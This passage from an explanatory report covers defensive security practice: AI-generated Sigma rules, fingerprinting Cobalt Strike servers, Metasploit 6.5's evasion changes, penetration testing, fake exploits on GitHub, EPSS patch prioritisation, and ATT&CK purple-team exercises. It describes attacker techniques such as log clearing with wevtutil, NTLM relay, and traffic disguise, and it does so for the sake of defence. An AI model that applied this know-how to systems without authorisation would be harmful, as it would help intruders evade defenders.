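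The ARMS system starts from an existing Sigma rule and the attack technique it is meant to detect. It looks for related techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. Techniques count as related if they belong to the same family in the catalogue, have similar enough descriptions, or share both a tactical purpose and prerequisites. An AI model discards techniques that make no sense for the organisation, such as attacks on Macs where there are none. For each remaining technique, ARMS searches Atomic Red Team, a public library of scripted attacks, for the closest script. It then gives the model the old command and the new one, and prompts it to write a rule that detects the new one. Defenders can therefore use Atomic Red Team to extend rules they may have written from another public collection of attacks.

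From 50 randomly chosen Sigma rules, the ARMS system produced between 168 and 179 new ones, depending on the AI model. GPT-4o on its own produced 93, about a third of which repeated the original rule. According to the paper's summary, about 92% of the new rules detect the original behaviour despite the changed technique. That figure is based on reviewers' judgments, not a measured detection rate. A security practitioner and an AI model judged whether each rule kept the purpose of the original, and approved between 89% and 96% of them.

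Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also attacked a Windows machine with the automated attack program Caldera and ran the applicable rules on its logs. For each version of ARMS, between 49 and 55 rules applied to this set-up, and at least 94.1% of them detected an attack. The research questions did not cover false alarms, although each of the 50 original rules now comes with three or four others, and an analyst has to deal with whatever they flag.

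Some of the new techniques also probably aren't real alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, ARMS starts from a technique for listing user accounts and accepts one for listing running programs. Both share the tactical purpose of finding out about the network, but an intruder who needs account names can't get them from a list of programs. A rule for the second technique may well be useful, but it doesn't close the gap in detecting the first.

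### The extra space in Cobalt Strike

Rules based on accidental quirks in a tool can work very well until attackers learn about them. Cobalt Strike consists of a beacon, which runs on the compromised machine, and a team server, from which operators control the beacon. Operators can load a profile to change what the beacon's traffic looks like, which makes it hard to write network rules for. But an analyst at the Dutch security company Fox-IT noticed that the team server's web replies contained an extra space.

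Fox-IT's *How an anomalous space led to fingerprinting* (2019) traces the extra space in Cobalt Strike's replies to NanoHTTPD, the open-source web server inside the tool. The space served no purpose in an attack, and loading a profile did not remove it. It had probably been there since Cobalt Strike's first version in 2012. Since few other public servers ran NanoHTTPD, a reply with the extra space very likely came from Cobalt Strike. Fox-IT used this to find team servers for a year and a half without telling anyone outside the company.

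On 2 January 2019 the vendor, Strategic Cyber, released version 3.13 without the space. This prompted Fox-IT to go public, according to Help Net Security's *Bug in Cobalt Strike pentesting tool used to identify malicious servers*. In late February Fox-IT published a Snort rule and a list of 7,718 hosts that had shown the space in internet scans since 2015. The list included servers used by the espionage group APT10 and criminal gangs, but also legitimate red teams' servers and some ordinary websites. Fox-IT expected the rule to remain useful because people with cracked copies don't receive updates.

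For a few months it did. Recorded Future's *A Multi-Method Approach to Identifying Rogue Cobalt Strike Servers* repeated the search and found 388 new servers with the space in February 2019 but only 90 in April. Some of this fall may be an artefact, because 248 devices on one network appeared for only one day in February. Without them, the number would have fallen from 140 to 90. In April, 441 servers with the space were still running, a few more than in January. The criminal group FIN6 was using two servers in the same campaign, one with the space and one without.

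The cracked copies soon began to catch up. On 5 April, three months after version 3.13 was released, someone posted a cracked copy of it on a criminal forum, although other members complained that parts were missing.

Strategic Cyber itself helped make team servers harder to find. Its *Cobalt Strike Team Server Population Study*, released a week before Fox-IT's article, listed several default settings that gave team servers away, such as a security certificate that came with the product, and explained how to change them. The company was thinking of its customers. It had shared the survey's results with outsiders, one of whom posted addresses from them on Twitter, including some that belonged to customers' red teams. A defender who can spot every team server on the internet can also spot the ones in an authorised test, and the test then shows little about how the defender would cope with a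 real intruder.

Many attackers ignored the advice. Recorded Future (2021) found that they often kept the default settings, and that even advanced groups sometimes customised one component and left the defaults in another. Fox-IT's team also found new fingerprints. *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons* (Hu, 2022) reports that by February 2022 the team had collected more than 128,000 beacons from over 24,000 team servers. This time the team did not publish its methods, because attackers read such articles too.

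One of the clues that Hu did publish is a number that appears in every beacon. The vendor's licence server gives each installation its own number, but people who crack the software usually overwrite it with a fixed value, so a beacon with that value is probably malicious. In the break-ins that Hu's team investigated, the beacons carried numbers already known to be bad.

Fox-IT's two decisions show a drawback of sharing rules. While a fingerprint is secret, it protects only the clients of the company that found it. Publishing it extends that protection to anyone who can load it into a detection system, but also gives attackers, and in this case the vendor, a reason to remove the feature the fingerprint depends on.

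### Google's signatures for cracked copies

In November 2022, Google took advantage of the delay before new versions of Cobalt Strike are cracked by publishing 165 signatures for 34 versions of the tool. The signatures are YARA rules, which search files for characteristic sequences of bytes, whereas Fox-IT's rule searched network traffic.

SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse* explains that this was possible because Cobalt Strike stored ready-made beacons, and the small programs that install them, in its program file instead of building them afresh for every attack. They were under a simple encoding that anyone could reverse. Google collected 275 different copies of that file, from about 2012 up to version 4.7, and estimated that they contained at least 340 components its signatures had to cover. The installers hardly changed between versions, but nearly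 every release had a new beacon, so a signature for the beacon could show which version an intruder was using.

VirusTotal's *Stopping Cobalt Strike with YARA* (2022) describes how to write such rules. VirusTotal, Google's service for checking suspicious files, has a huge collection of them. An engineer can look for bytes that all the samples share and that are rare in the rest of the collection. Google's engineers instead took the components apart to find something unique, which took more work. With either method, VirusTotal recommends starting with loose rules, tightening them until they match only the intended samples, and then running them on legitimate programs to check for false alarms.

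Google deliberately left the newest version of Cobalt Strike out of its YARA rules because paying customers use it. TechTarget's *Google's new YARA rules fight malicious Cobalt Strike use* quotes Google engineer Greg Sinclair as saying that cracked copies are "typically at least one release version behind". Google therefore uses a copy's age as a sign of who is using it. A hospital can block every version the rules cover with little risk of disrupting its own penetration testers, as long as they keep their software up to date.

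Signatures for older versions work well against attackers who use old copies, and many do. Hu found that version 4.0, from December 2019, remained popular until January 2021. The signatures don't work against criminals with a current copy, and the ransomware gang Conti spent $60,000 to get a valid one, according to Hu. Each time the vendor releases a new version, somebody also has to write a signature for the previous version's beacon before crackers get hold of it.

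### Metasploit 6.5

Defenders can't rely on such a delay with a free tool. Criminals can download a new version of Metasploit on the day it comes out, and recent versions have removed features that made its attacks easy to recognise.

All of Metasploit's Windows payloads contain a short piece of code called the block API. A payload has to call functions that are built into Windows, for example to open a network connection. It contains a number calculated from each function's name rather than the name itself, which a defender could search for, and the block API finds the function that matches the number. The code used to be identical in every payload, so it was an obvious target for signatures. More than five years ago, Metasploit's developers began to shuffle the code's instructions each time it was used, but the numbers stayed the same, and security researchers continued to write about them.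 *Metasploit Framework 6.5 Released* (Rapid7, 30 July 2026) announced that Metasploit now randomises the numbers as well.

Version 6.5 also gives Metasploit users a new way to disguise their network traffic. Meterpreter, the program they most often run on a compromised machine, can now load the kind of traffic profile that Cobalt Strike made popular. Rapid7's example imitates someone browsing for books on Amazon. The profiles use the same format as those for other tools, so Metasploit users can use the many that are already public. However, when a small first program has to download the rest of Meterpreter, the profile takes effect only after the download.

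Rapid7 reasonably argues that the release improves "the realism of modern security testing". If a hospital's detection system catches its penetration testers by matching a number that has been in Metasploit for years, the hospital still doesn't know whether it would notice an intruder who had written a different payload or disguised the traffic, as capable intruders do.

Rapid7 does not discuss how the changes affect defenders. A rule that searches for the old numbers will still match payloads from older versions, but not from 6.5, and a rule for Meterpreter's usual web traffic will miss anyone who loads a profile. The changes do not affect rules that detect what the payload does later, such as reading passwords from memory. In the dispute of 2019 and 2020, red-teamers defended public tools partly by arguing that intruders who used them were easier to catch. Each such release makes this less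 true, and the defenders who depend most on ready-made signatures are the least able to replace them.

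## Penetration testing and the repairs it prompts

A repair is harder to evade than a detection rule. Once the hospital installs a version of its server program that handles long names correctly, the overlong name has no effect, however well an intruder disguises it. Penetration testers use public exploits to show an organisation which repairs it needs, and then to check that the repairs work.

### From scan to retest

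Suppose the hospital's public website runs on WordPress 7.0.1, and the hospital hires a tester. They agree in writing which machines she may attack, when, and whom she should call if something breaks. She scans the web server with Nmap to see which services it offers, and identifies WordPress and its version from the site's pages.

Next she searches Metasploit, which now has about 4,500 modules, for one that fits. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026) lists a module, added in August 2026, that works without a password on WordPress 6.9.0 to 6.9.4 and 7.0.0 to 7.0.1. The module combines two flaws. One makes WordPress send a request to the wrong part of the program, and the other lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. The module uses them to gain higher privileges, install a plugin that contains the payload, and open a remote session.

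A failed exploit can crash a server, so the tester first runs the module's check, if it has one. A check estimates whether the target is vulnerable without attempting the full exploit, for instance by reading a version number or sending a harmless request. If the site looks vulnerable, she enters its address, chooses a payload and launches the exploit. If it works, she has a command line on the web server. She notes which account she controls and what she could reach from it, such as the booking database. Then she takes a screenshot as evidence and removes the plugin. Rapid7's workflow for AI agents that operate Metasploit follows much the same sequence, up to the open session.

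Her report explains what she did, what an intruder could have done with the same access, and how to prevent it, in this case by upgrading to an unaffected version. The hospital's administrators test the upgrade on a copy of the site, install it, and ask her to come back.

For the retest, she runs the same module again and also confirms that the new version is running, because the module can fail even if the software is still vulnerable. A firewall may be blocking the exact request that the module sends, and a slightly different request would get through, just as mutant exploits got past Snort.

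Upgrades can't fix some of the problems that a penetration test finds. Metasploit 6.5 automates an attack called NTLMRelay2Self, which tricks a Windows computer into logging in to the attacker's server. The attacker forwards that login to the domain controller, the machine that manages a company's accounts, and uses the result to gain higher privileges on the computer. Rapid7 notes that the attacker needs an ordinary account on the computer and that no patch exists. Defenders have to change their settings so that the domain controller rejects forwarded logins.

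### What a working exploit adds

Vulnerability scanners often rely on version numbers, which can be misleading. Linux distributors regularly fix a flaw without changing the version number the program reports, so a scanner may flag a machine that is already patched. In other cases the version is vulnerable, but the attack also requires another condition that the machine may not meet.

Two more of the August modules show how much an exploit's success can depend on the site. One attacks JCE, an editor for the website program Joomla, in every version up to 2.9.99.4. It can run the attacker's code only if outsiders can open the site's temporary folder directly. The other attacks Ghost, a publishing program, and requires a staff or administrator login. A scanner that only reads version numbers would report both as flaws that let an attacker run code. A tester who tries the exploit finds out whether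 the site meets the conditions.

El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya (2025) observe in *SecurePoC* that testers are expected to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, not merely to locate it. A demonstration probably also helps get the flaw fixed. A hospital's system administrator with several hundred scanner findings marked "critical" can put off any one of them, but this is harder after seeing a screenshot of the hospital's booking database that a tester obtained by exploiting the flaw.

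A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one. The module may be unreliable or written for a different set-up. Most published flaws have no Metasploit module, and the tester has only a few weeks and a limited list of machines. An intruder can ignore that list and come in with a stolen password, through a supplier, or through a flaw published the day after the test. The retest shows that the hospital has closed one route, but testing whether its staff would have noticed the break-in takes a different kind of exercise.

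### Required tests and shared checks

Many organisations run penetration tests because they have to. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies impose on businesses that handle card payments, requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change, as well as vulnerability scans every three months. The standard also requires organisations to correct the exploitable weaknesses that the penetration test finds and repeat the test to verify the correction.

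The requirement covers only the systems that handle card data or could affect their security. If the hospital takes card payments on a properly separated network, it can comply without anyone testing the system that holds its patient records. New exploits also appear during the long gap between annual tests.

Shared libraries of automatic checks help to fill the gap. Nuclei is an open-source scanner from the company ProjectDiscovery. It runs short text files called templates, and volunteers and staff maintain a public collection of thousands of them. Each template lists a request to send and the reply that would reveal a problem. A simple one for the phpinfo leak requests `/phpinfo.php` and then tests the reply like this:

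```
matchers-condition: and
matchers:
  - type: word
    words: ["PHP Version"]
  - type: status
    status: [200]
```

The scanner reports a finding only if the page contains the words "PHP Version" and the server returns status code 200. Both this template and the better Suricata rule described earlier look for specific text in the server's reply. But the Suricata rule can raise an alert only after somebody requests the page, while the hospital can run the template every night and remove the page before an intruder finds it.

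When a researcher publishes a proof of concept, someone can often turn it into a template that checks for the flaw without doing damage. Thousands of organisations can then run the check without reading the exploit. They still have to repair the flaw themselves, and attackers can use the same template to search the internet for sites that are still vulnerable.

### Exploits from strangers

A tester who finds no Metasploit module for a vulnerability may turn to GitHub. The maintainers of Metasploit and of the exploit archive Exploit-DB vet what they publish, but anyone can upload a proof of concept to GitHub. If the code contains a hidden attack on whoever runs it, the tester may let an intruder into her own machine or her client's network.

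El Yadmani and colleagues searched GitHub for repositories that mention flaws from 2016 to 2024, removed duplicates, and classed 508 of the remaining 20,423 (2.5%) as likely malicious. Ordinary antivirus methods don't help much with these repositories, because every exploit does suspicious things such as opening a remote command line. The researchers instead looked for signs that the code might attack its user: bundled program files, fixed internet addresses, and payloads hidden by encoding. They then compared what they found with two services that keep records of malicious files and addresses.

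The true number could be higher, because an address that belonged to criminals in 2020 may look harmless by the time a researcher checks it, and a well-disguised payload may show none of the signs. It could also be lower, because some legitimate exploits include program files that antivirus products flag. The figure counts repositories, not downloads, so it isn't the chance that a tester's next download will be malicious.

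ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025) describes how criminals who had infected gamers through cheats for Roblox and Counter-Strike switched to targeting software developers and security administrators. They set up repositories of supposed exploits for new flaws in Windows and WordPress, with descriptions that were probably written by AI. The download was a password-protected archive containing a program that installed the WebRAT malware.

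A far more common problem is code that doesn't work. In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that his team at the security company VulnCheck, which reviews repositories by hand, used to accept about 51% of new GitHub exploits but accepted only about 45% in the first seven and a half months of 2026. The team most often rejected repositories because they contained no exploit, and many of those were long AI-written summaries. The second most common reason was that the exploit was a fake written by AI. One fake claimed to attack a flaw in libssh2, a library for encrypted connections, but never set up the encryption that the attack requires.

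VulnCheck sells vetted exploit data, so it has an interest in making free exploit data look bad. But someone also took the company's own scanner for a flaw in Juniper devices, added a few lines that download and run a malicious program, and put it back on GitHub. Peterson advises people not to run any code they can't read.

### Which flaws to repair first

Public exploit code also affects repairs at organisations that never run it. No hospital, for example, can install every patch at once, and a flaw with a working public exploit is an obvious candidate to patch first.

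Defenders have traditionally ranked flaws for repair using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 but doesn't predict whether anyone will attack it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes EPSS scores every day.

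In *The EPSS Model*, FIRST says it collects information about every published flaw and the date each item became public. Partner companies supply records of attacks from intrusion detection systems, software on their customers' machines, and honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attackers). FIRST trains a machine-learning model on 12 months of these records to learn which features tend to precede an attack. It then compares the model's estimates with what attackers did in the following two months, using data left out of training.

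*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists published exploit code among the inputs to FIRST's Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), along with a flaw's age, vendor, CVSS ratings and online mentions. FIRST also records when a Metasploit module for a flaw came out, so the model can learn how attacks change afterwards. Outsiders can't tell how much weight the model gives exploit code for a particular flaw, because FIRST does not release the model or its underlying data.

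EPSS's data partners record exploitation attempts, whether or not they succeed. They find many of these attempts because a detection rule fired, so defenders who turn an exploit into a rule also help EPSS track who is using it. A flaw that has no rule may draw more attempts than the partners record.

### How well EPSS predicts

When defenders choose which flaws to repair, precision is the share of selected flaws that attackers go on to target, and recall is the share of targeted flaws that were selected. FIRST compared two methods of selecting flaws on a set of 139,473 in October 2023, when version 3 of EPSS was in use. Attackers targeted 3,852 of those flaws in the following 30 days. *Introducing EPSS v4*, published by Empirical Security, which now runs the model's development, made a similar comparison for the version released in March 2025.

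| Method | Share of flaws selected | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or higher (October 2023) | 57.4% | 4.0% | 82.2% |
| EPSS version 3, score of 0.1 or higher (October 2023) | 2.7% | 65.2% | 63.2% |
| CVSS of 7 or higher (version 4 comparison) | 50.7% | about 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4, threshold set to match that recall | 6% | 47% | about 74.6% |

At a threshold of 0.1, version 3 selected 3,735 flaws, and attackers targeted 2,435 of them. The CVSS method caught more of the targeted flaws, but it had to select 80,024 flaws to do so. The two comparisons use different attack data, because version 4 added records of malware and of detections on individual machines. The table therefore doesn't show whether version 4 is better or worse than version 3.

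Other figures for the same threshold differ. Tenable's *EPSS Shows Strong Performance in Predicting Exploits*, which summarises a July 2024 report by FIRST and the Cyentia Institute, gives a precision of about 50% and a recall of about 80% at 0.1. At 0.6 it gives a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. The difference probably comes from the data, since FIRST's own comparison left out every flaw without a current CVSS score. Thresholds also don't carry over between versions. Empirical Security's *EPSS* compares versions 3 and 4 and shows that most thresholds select a different number of flaws in each, so the workload of a hospital that kept its old threshold in March 2025 would have changed.

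EPSS version 5 came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports scores of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data, using a measure of how well the model ranks exploited flaws above others. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The announcement doesn't give precision and recall at a threshold, which a hospital would need to plan its work.

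All these figures come from people who build EPSS or work closely with them. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran a much harder outside test of version 4 in *Ties at the Top*. They scored each new flaw 30 days after publication, left out any that CISA already listed as exploited, and selected the top 5%. Then they counted how many of those CISA added to its list in the next 180 days.

For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, EPSS selected 1,919 and caught 16 of the 40 that CISA later listed, a recall of 40% and a precision of 0.83%. CVSS caught 5. It might have caught up to 9 if ties had been broken differently, because so many flaws tied at 9.8 that publication order decided most of the selection. In the first quarter of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4, but these numbers are too small to show which is better.

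Precision is low mostly because the test counts a selected flaw as a success only if CISA added it to its list. CISA added only 40 of the 38,368 flaws in this group, while EPSS's partners see attacks on about 12,000 flaws a month, many of them old. Some of the other selected flaws may well have been exploited without reaching CISA's list. Still, the test resembles a decision that hospitals have to make every week about a new flaw not yet known to have been exploited, and both methods missed 21 of the 40.

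EPSS scores can also change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw published on 19 December 2025 whose score rose from 0.035 after a week to 0.638 after a month. CISA listed it in March. An organisation with a threshold of 0.1 that checked the score only once, in the first week, would have postponed the repair.

Fake exploits could distort these scores. *FORGE* (2026) criticises EPSS for relying on the existence of exploit code without checking that the code works. Peterson says many commercial products likewise count GitHub repositories as a sign of risk without filtering them. A well-known flaw attracts fake exploits written by AI, which could make it look more dangerous than a lesser-known flaw with one working exploit. Empirical Security says EPSS version 5 has a better classifier for recognising repositories that matter, but the company gives no error rate.

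### How fast organisations repair flaws

Research by Cyentia and Kenna Security, cited by FIRST, found that most organisations fix an average of 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities a month. More than half of all published vulnerabilities have a CVSS score of 7 or higher, so an organisation could not fix all of those at that rate before the next month's arrived. It could probably fix the few per cent that EPSS selects. The proportions on its own machines will differ from those among published vulnerabilities, but the gap is wide enough for the conclusion to hold for most organisations.

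Attackers usually move faster than that. Shoaib and colleagues found that, among serious flaws on CISA's list with a public proof of concept, the proof of concept appeared a median of 12 days after disclosure. They also note that attempts to exploit Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read the memory of encrypted web servers, began within a day of its disclosure in 2014. Owners of popular websites patched quickly at first, but patching levelled off after about two weeks.

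These figures cover all open vulnerabilities, however the organisation learned of them. They don't show whether organisations fix a flaw sooner when a penetration tester has demonstrated it than when a scanner has listed it, though faster repair is the main benefit claimed for demonstrating flaws.

### Mimikatz and Windows passwords

A penetration test improves one organisation's defences, but when a vendor changes the product itself, the repair also reaches hospitals that have never hired a tester.

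Benjamin Delpy released Mimikatz in 2011. At the time, Windows kept the passwords of logged-in users in memory in a form that could be decrypted, to support an old login method called WDigest. Anyone with administrator rights on the machine could extract them. Delpy told Wired in 2017 that he had reported this to Microsoft before the release, and that the company declined to treat it as a flaw because an attacker would already need control of the machine.

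Microsoft changed its position in stages. Windows 8.1, released in October 2013, stopped keeping these passwords by default and let administrators run the program that holds login secrets as a protected process, which ordinary administrator tools can't read. An update in May 2014 let owners of Windows 7 and 8 turn off the stored passwords too. In July 2015, the business editions of Windows 10 added Credential Guard, which moves some login secrets into a small virtual machine that the rest of Windows can't read. Microsoft did not begin turning it on by default for suitable business computers until 2022, with Windows 11.

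scriptjunkie credits Mimikatz with both the protected process and Credential Guard, but wrote as a defender of public tools. The credit is most convincing for the stored passwords, because on Delpy's account a private report had already failed to bring about the change. For Credential Guard, Mimikatz has to share it. The feature also protects password hashes, scrambled versions of passwords that Windows accepts in place of the real ones, and Paul Ashton had published a way to log in with a stolen hash in 1997.

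### Empire and PowerShell logging

PowerShell attracts intruders because it comes with Windows and can run a script without saving it to disk, where antivirus software would find it. Matt Graeber's PowerSploit, a public collection of PowerShell attack scripts, made this easy from 2012.

In June 2015 Microsoft announced two countermeasures for Windows 10, which it released at the end of July. Script block logging records the code that PowerShell runs, with any disguise removed. The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) passes a script to the installed antivirus program just before the script runs. Both help mainly with detection, but they also repair the product, because defenders previously often had no record of the script to write a rule for.

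Empire can't have prompted either feature, because Will Schroeder and his colleagues first presented it in August 2015, a few days after Windows 10 came out. PowerSploit and similar tools could have, and so could the real intruders who were using PowerShell by then, but the order of events doesn't show which of them did.

Empire's developers stopped work on it in the summer of 2019. Chris Ross, one of the developers, explained that they had built it to demonstrate what an intruder could do with PowerShell and to raise awareness of attacks that only advanced groups were using at the time. He considered that goal achieved, and pointed to the better logging and scanning that defenders now had. The tool remained available because the security company BC Security continued developing it from a copy, and that version set off the argument on Twitter later that year.

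The repair also left a gap for a decade because Windows still included PowerShell 2.0, which supports neither feature. An intruder could sometimes avoid both features by starting the old version. Microsoft announced in 2017 that it would phase out PowerShell 2.0 and began removing it from Windows 11 in August 2025.

### Firesheep and encrypted websites

In 2010 many websites encrypted only the login page. After login, the browser identified the user with a session cookie, a short code that it sent unencrypted with every request. On an open wireless network, such as a café's, anyone nearby could copy the cookie and use the account.

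Security specialists had known for years that an attacker on the same network could copy an unencrypted login cookie and use it to enter someone's account. On 24 October 2010, Eric Butler released Firesheep, a Firefox add-on that automated the attack. It monitored the local network and displayed the names and photographs of people logged in to sites such as Facebook and Twitter. Double-clicking on a person logged the user in as them. Butler said he wanted to pressure websites to encrypt the whole visit with HTTPS, which hides the cookie as well as the password.

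Facebook offered HTTPS as an option in January 2011, and Twitter did so in March. Twitter made it the default in February 2012, and Facebook had made it the default for all users by the end of July 2013.

The only evidence that Firesheep caused these changes is that they came after it, and there were other causes. Google had made HTTPS the default for Gmail in January 2010, nine months before Firesheep. Facebook said within days of Firesheep's release that it was already testing HTTPS. In early January 2011, Facebook also sent Tunisian users' logins over HTTPS in response to the theft of their passwords during the uprising there. Firesheep may have sped up the changes by making an old problem visible to journalists and users, but the websites were already moving toward HTTPS.

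## Adversary emulation and purple-team exercises

The hospital can use adversary emulation to find out whether its staff would notice a break-in. Defenders replay the techniques of real attackers on their own machines and check whether their defences stop or detect each one. The red and blue teams often do this together, as a purple-team exercise.

### ATT&CK, Atomic Red Team and Caldera

The two teams need a common name for what they are testing, and most take it from MITRE ATT&CK. The catalogue began in 2013 in a research project at MITRE, an American non-profit organisation (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025, *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward*). It sorts attacks by tactic, the attacker's goal, and by technique, a way of reaching that goal. For example, the technique Indicator Removal (T1070) covers ways of destroying evidence and belongs to the tactic Defense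 Evasion. Many techniques have sub-techniques. Procedures are the level below these and describe exactly what a particular group did, down to the command it typed. Version 11, from 2022, had 14 tactics and 191 techniques for company networks.

The security company Red Canary started Atomic Red Team, a collection of scripted attacks filed under ATT&CK's technique numbers. Most of the scripts carry out one procedure in a few lines, starting as if an intruder were already on the machine. Many include a second command that undoes the change.

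MITRE's Caldera runs longer attacks than Atomic Red Team. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on a test machine and chooses a list of actions that imitate a particular group. The agent carries them out in turn, and Caldera can use what one action finds, such as a user name, in the next. A hospital might use Atomic Red Team to check one new rule quickly, and Caldera to see how its defences cope with a whole break-in.

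### One technique through the loop

Suppose the hospital's engineer reads that a ransomware gang clears the logs of Windows computers before it encrypts them. She finds the behaviour in ATT&CK under T1070 and looks up the sub-technique for Windows logs in Atomic Red Team. One of the tests there, shortened, looks like this:

```
attack_technique: T1070.001
atomic_tests:
- name: Clear Logs
  supported_platforms: [windows]
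  executor:
    name: command_prompt
    command: wevtutil cl #{log_name}
    elevation_required: true
```

The command runs `wevtutil`, a program that comes with Windows, and the `cl` option clears a log. The placeholder in curly brackets is for the log's name, which is System unless she picks another. The last line means the test needs administrator rights. She runs it on a spare laptop with the same settings and security software as the staff's laptops.

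Then she checks whether the laptop prevented the attack, whether a useful record reached the SIEM system, whether a rule raised an alert, and whether an analyst responded. On the first run, Windows clears the log. The SIEM system receives a record that `wevtutil` started, but not the options after its name, because Windows doesn't record these unless an administrator turns that setting on. Without them, the record doesn't show whether the program cleared a log or only listed one.

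The hospital's administrators sometimes use the command, so she leaves it enabled, turns on logging of command-line options and writes a detection rule. Carbon Black, a commercial security product, has a similar rule that matches `wevtutil.exe` with an option beginning with `cl` and ignores command lines that mention two common harmless programs. She and the analysts also agree on how they should respond to the alert. On the second run, the alert comes after a minute.

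A member of the red team now clears the same log with a PowerShell command, and nothing happens. The first rule looks for `wevtutil`, which this attack doesn't use. However, Windows writes an entry of its own in the System log whenever someone clears that log, whatever program they used. The laptops had not been sending the System log to the SIEM system. The engineer changes that, adds a rule for the entry, and asks for another run. The hospital's (invented) results might look like this:

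| Run | Prevented | Useful record in SIEM | Alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `wevtutil`, before any change | No | No | None | None |
| `wevtutil`, after the first rule | No | Yes | After 1 minute | Analyst disconnects the laptop after 12 minutes |
| PowerShell, after the first rule | No | No | None | None |
| PowerShell, after the second rule | No | Yes | After 1 minute | Analyst disconnects the laptop after 9 minutes |

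Defenders usually summarise exercise results with three measures. Technique coverage is the share of ATT&CK techniques for which they have at least one detection rule, or have detected at least one test. The detection rate is the share of test attacks that raised an alert. Time to detect is the time between an attack and its alert.

Coverage is the crudest of these. The hospital could mark T1070 as covered after writing the first rule, even though it had detected only one of the two procedures it tried. The second rule closed a gap but left coverage unchanged. T1070 also includes deleting files and changing their timestamps, which neither rule would detect.

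The detection rate can show improvement, but it depends on which attacks the team runs, and a team that wants a good figure can choose only attacks it knows it will catch. Average time to detect excludes undetected attacks, so a hospital that catches only one attack in ten within a minute and misses the rest would still have an excellent average.

### What products mean by coverage

Security companies advertise their ATT&CK coverage, and customers use it to compare products. But two products that cover the same technique may not detect the same threats, according to *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* by Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024). They collected the rules of three commercial products in October 2022, along with the public Sigma rules, and counted the techniques that had at least one rule. For the two products with risk scores, they counted again using only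 the rules the vendor rated high risk.

| Rule set | Rules | Techniques with a rule | With a high-risk rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) | no risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 (79%) | not scored this way |

Splunk's and Elastic's coverage roughly halves in the last column. Analysts have limited time and usually look at high-risk alerts first, so these products may detect some of the other techniques only in alerts that nobody reads. The number of rules per technique varies widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which intruders run their code through trusted Windows programs, while about a tenth of the techniques in each product had only one rule each.

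A vendor that aimed for 100% coverage of ATT&CK techniques would probably make its product worse. All three commercial products lacked rules for the same 53 techniques, and Virkud and colleagues used ATT&CK's descriptions to work out why. They found no effective way to detect 21 of them, often because a rule would raise too many false alarms. Another eight take place on other people's systems. An intruder who studies a hospital's staff on social media, for example, leaves no trace on the hospital's computers. The researchers could think of a reason for all but two of the omissions.

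The labels are also inconsistent. Splunk and Elastic have almost identical rules for suspicious uses of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels its rule as a sign that an attacker is controlling the machine, while Splunk labels its rule as a sign that an attacker is stealing data. The researchers found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a criminal group, that at least two of the products named in their rules. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat.

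Some of this disagreement is reasonable. A criminal group does many things, and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. A member of MITRE's staff told the researchers that the variety might even be useful. The disagreement does little harm when an experienced analyst reads the label to understand an alert. But a hospital that buys a second product to fill gaps in its coverage may be paying for rules it already has under another label.

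MITRE advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, but staff at a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that some of its clients take 90% coverage to mean they are 90% secure. The researchers compared what the products' rules are meant to detect, but did not attack the products to see whether the rules worked.

### MITRE's product evaluations

Since 2018, MITRE has tested endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record what programs do on each computer and raise alerts. Vendors install their products in a test network, and MITRE replays the methods of one or two real attack groups step by step. For each step, it notes whether the product missed the event, recorded it without raising an alert, or raised one, and how much information the alert gave. In later rounds, it added separate protection tests, in which products could block the attack.

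MITRE publishes its evaluation results without ranking the products or interpreting the figures, so vendors can choose the most flattering number. In the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed to have detected all 20 steps. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) reexamined the published results in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* and found that these steps consisted of 174 smaller ones. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of them, recorded another 88 without raising an alarm, and raised an alarm for the remaining 64. CrowdStrike's claim makes sense only if detecting one part of a step counts as detecting all of it, much as one rule can mark a whole technique as covered.

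The evaluations also show that a technique label is a poor predictor of whether a product will detect an attack. Attackers often pack stolen files into an archive before sending them out, which ATT&CK calls Archive Collected Data. Every product MITRE tested in 2020 recorded this step. In the next round, in 2022, only one of 30 did, although most vendors' products had improved at recording attacks overall. Shen and colleagues conclude that the same technique can involve entirely different procedures, and that defenders need to measure detection in finer units than techniques.

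Products also differed in what they blocked. Twenty-two vendors took part in the nine protection tests of 2022. All but one blocked an attack that began with a malicious Word document, but only 12 blocked one that copied system information from the disk and the Windows registry, where Windows keeps its settings. Of the 17 products that supported Linux, 9 blocked the Linux attack.

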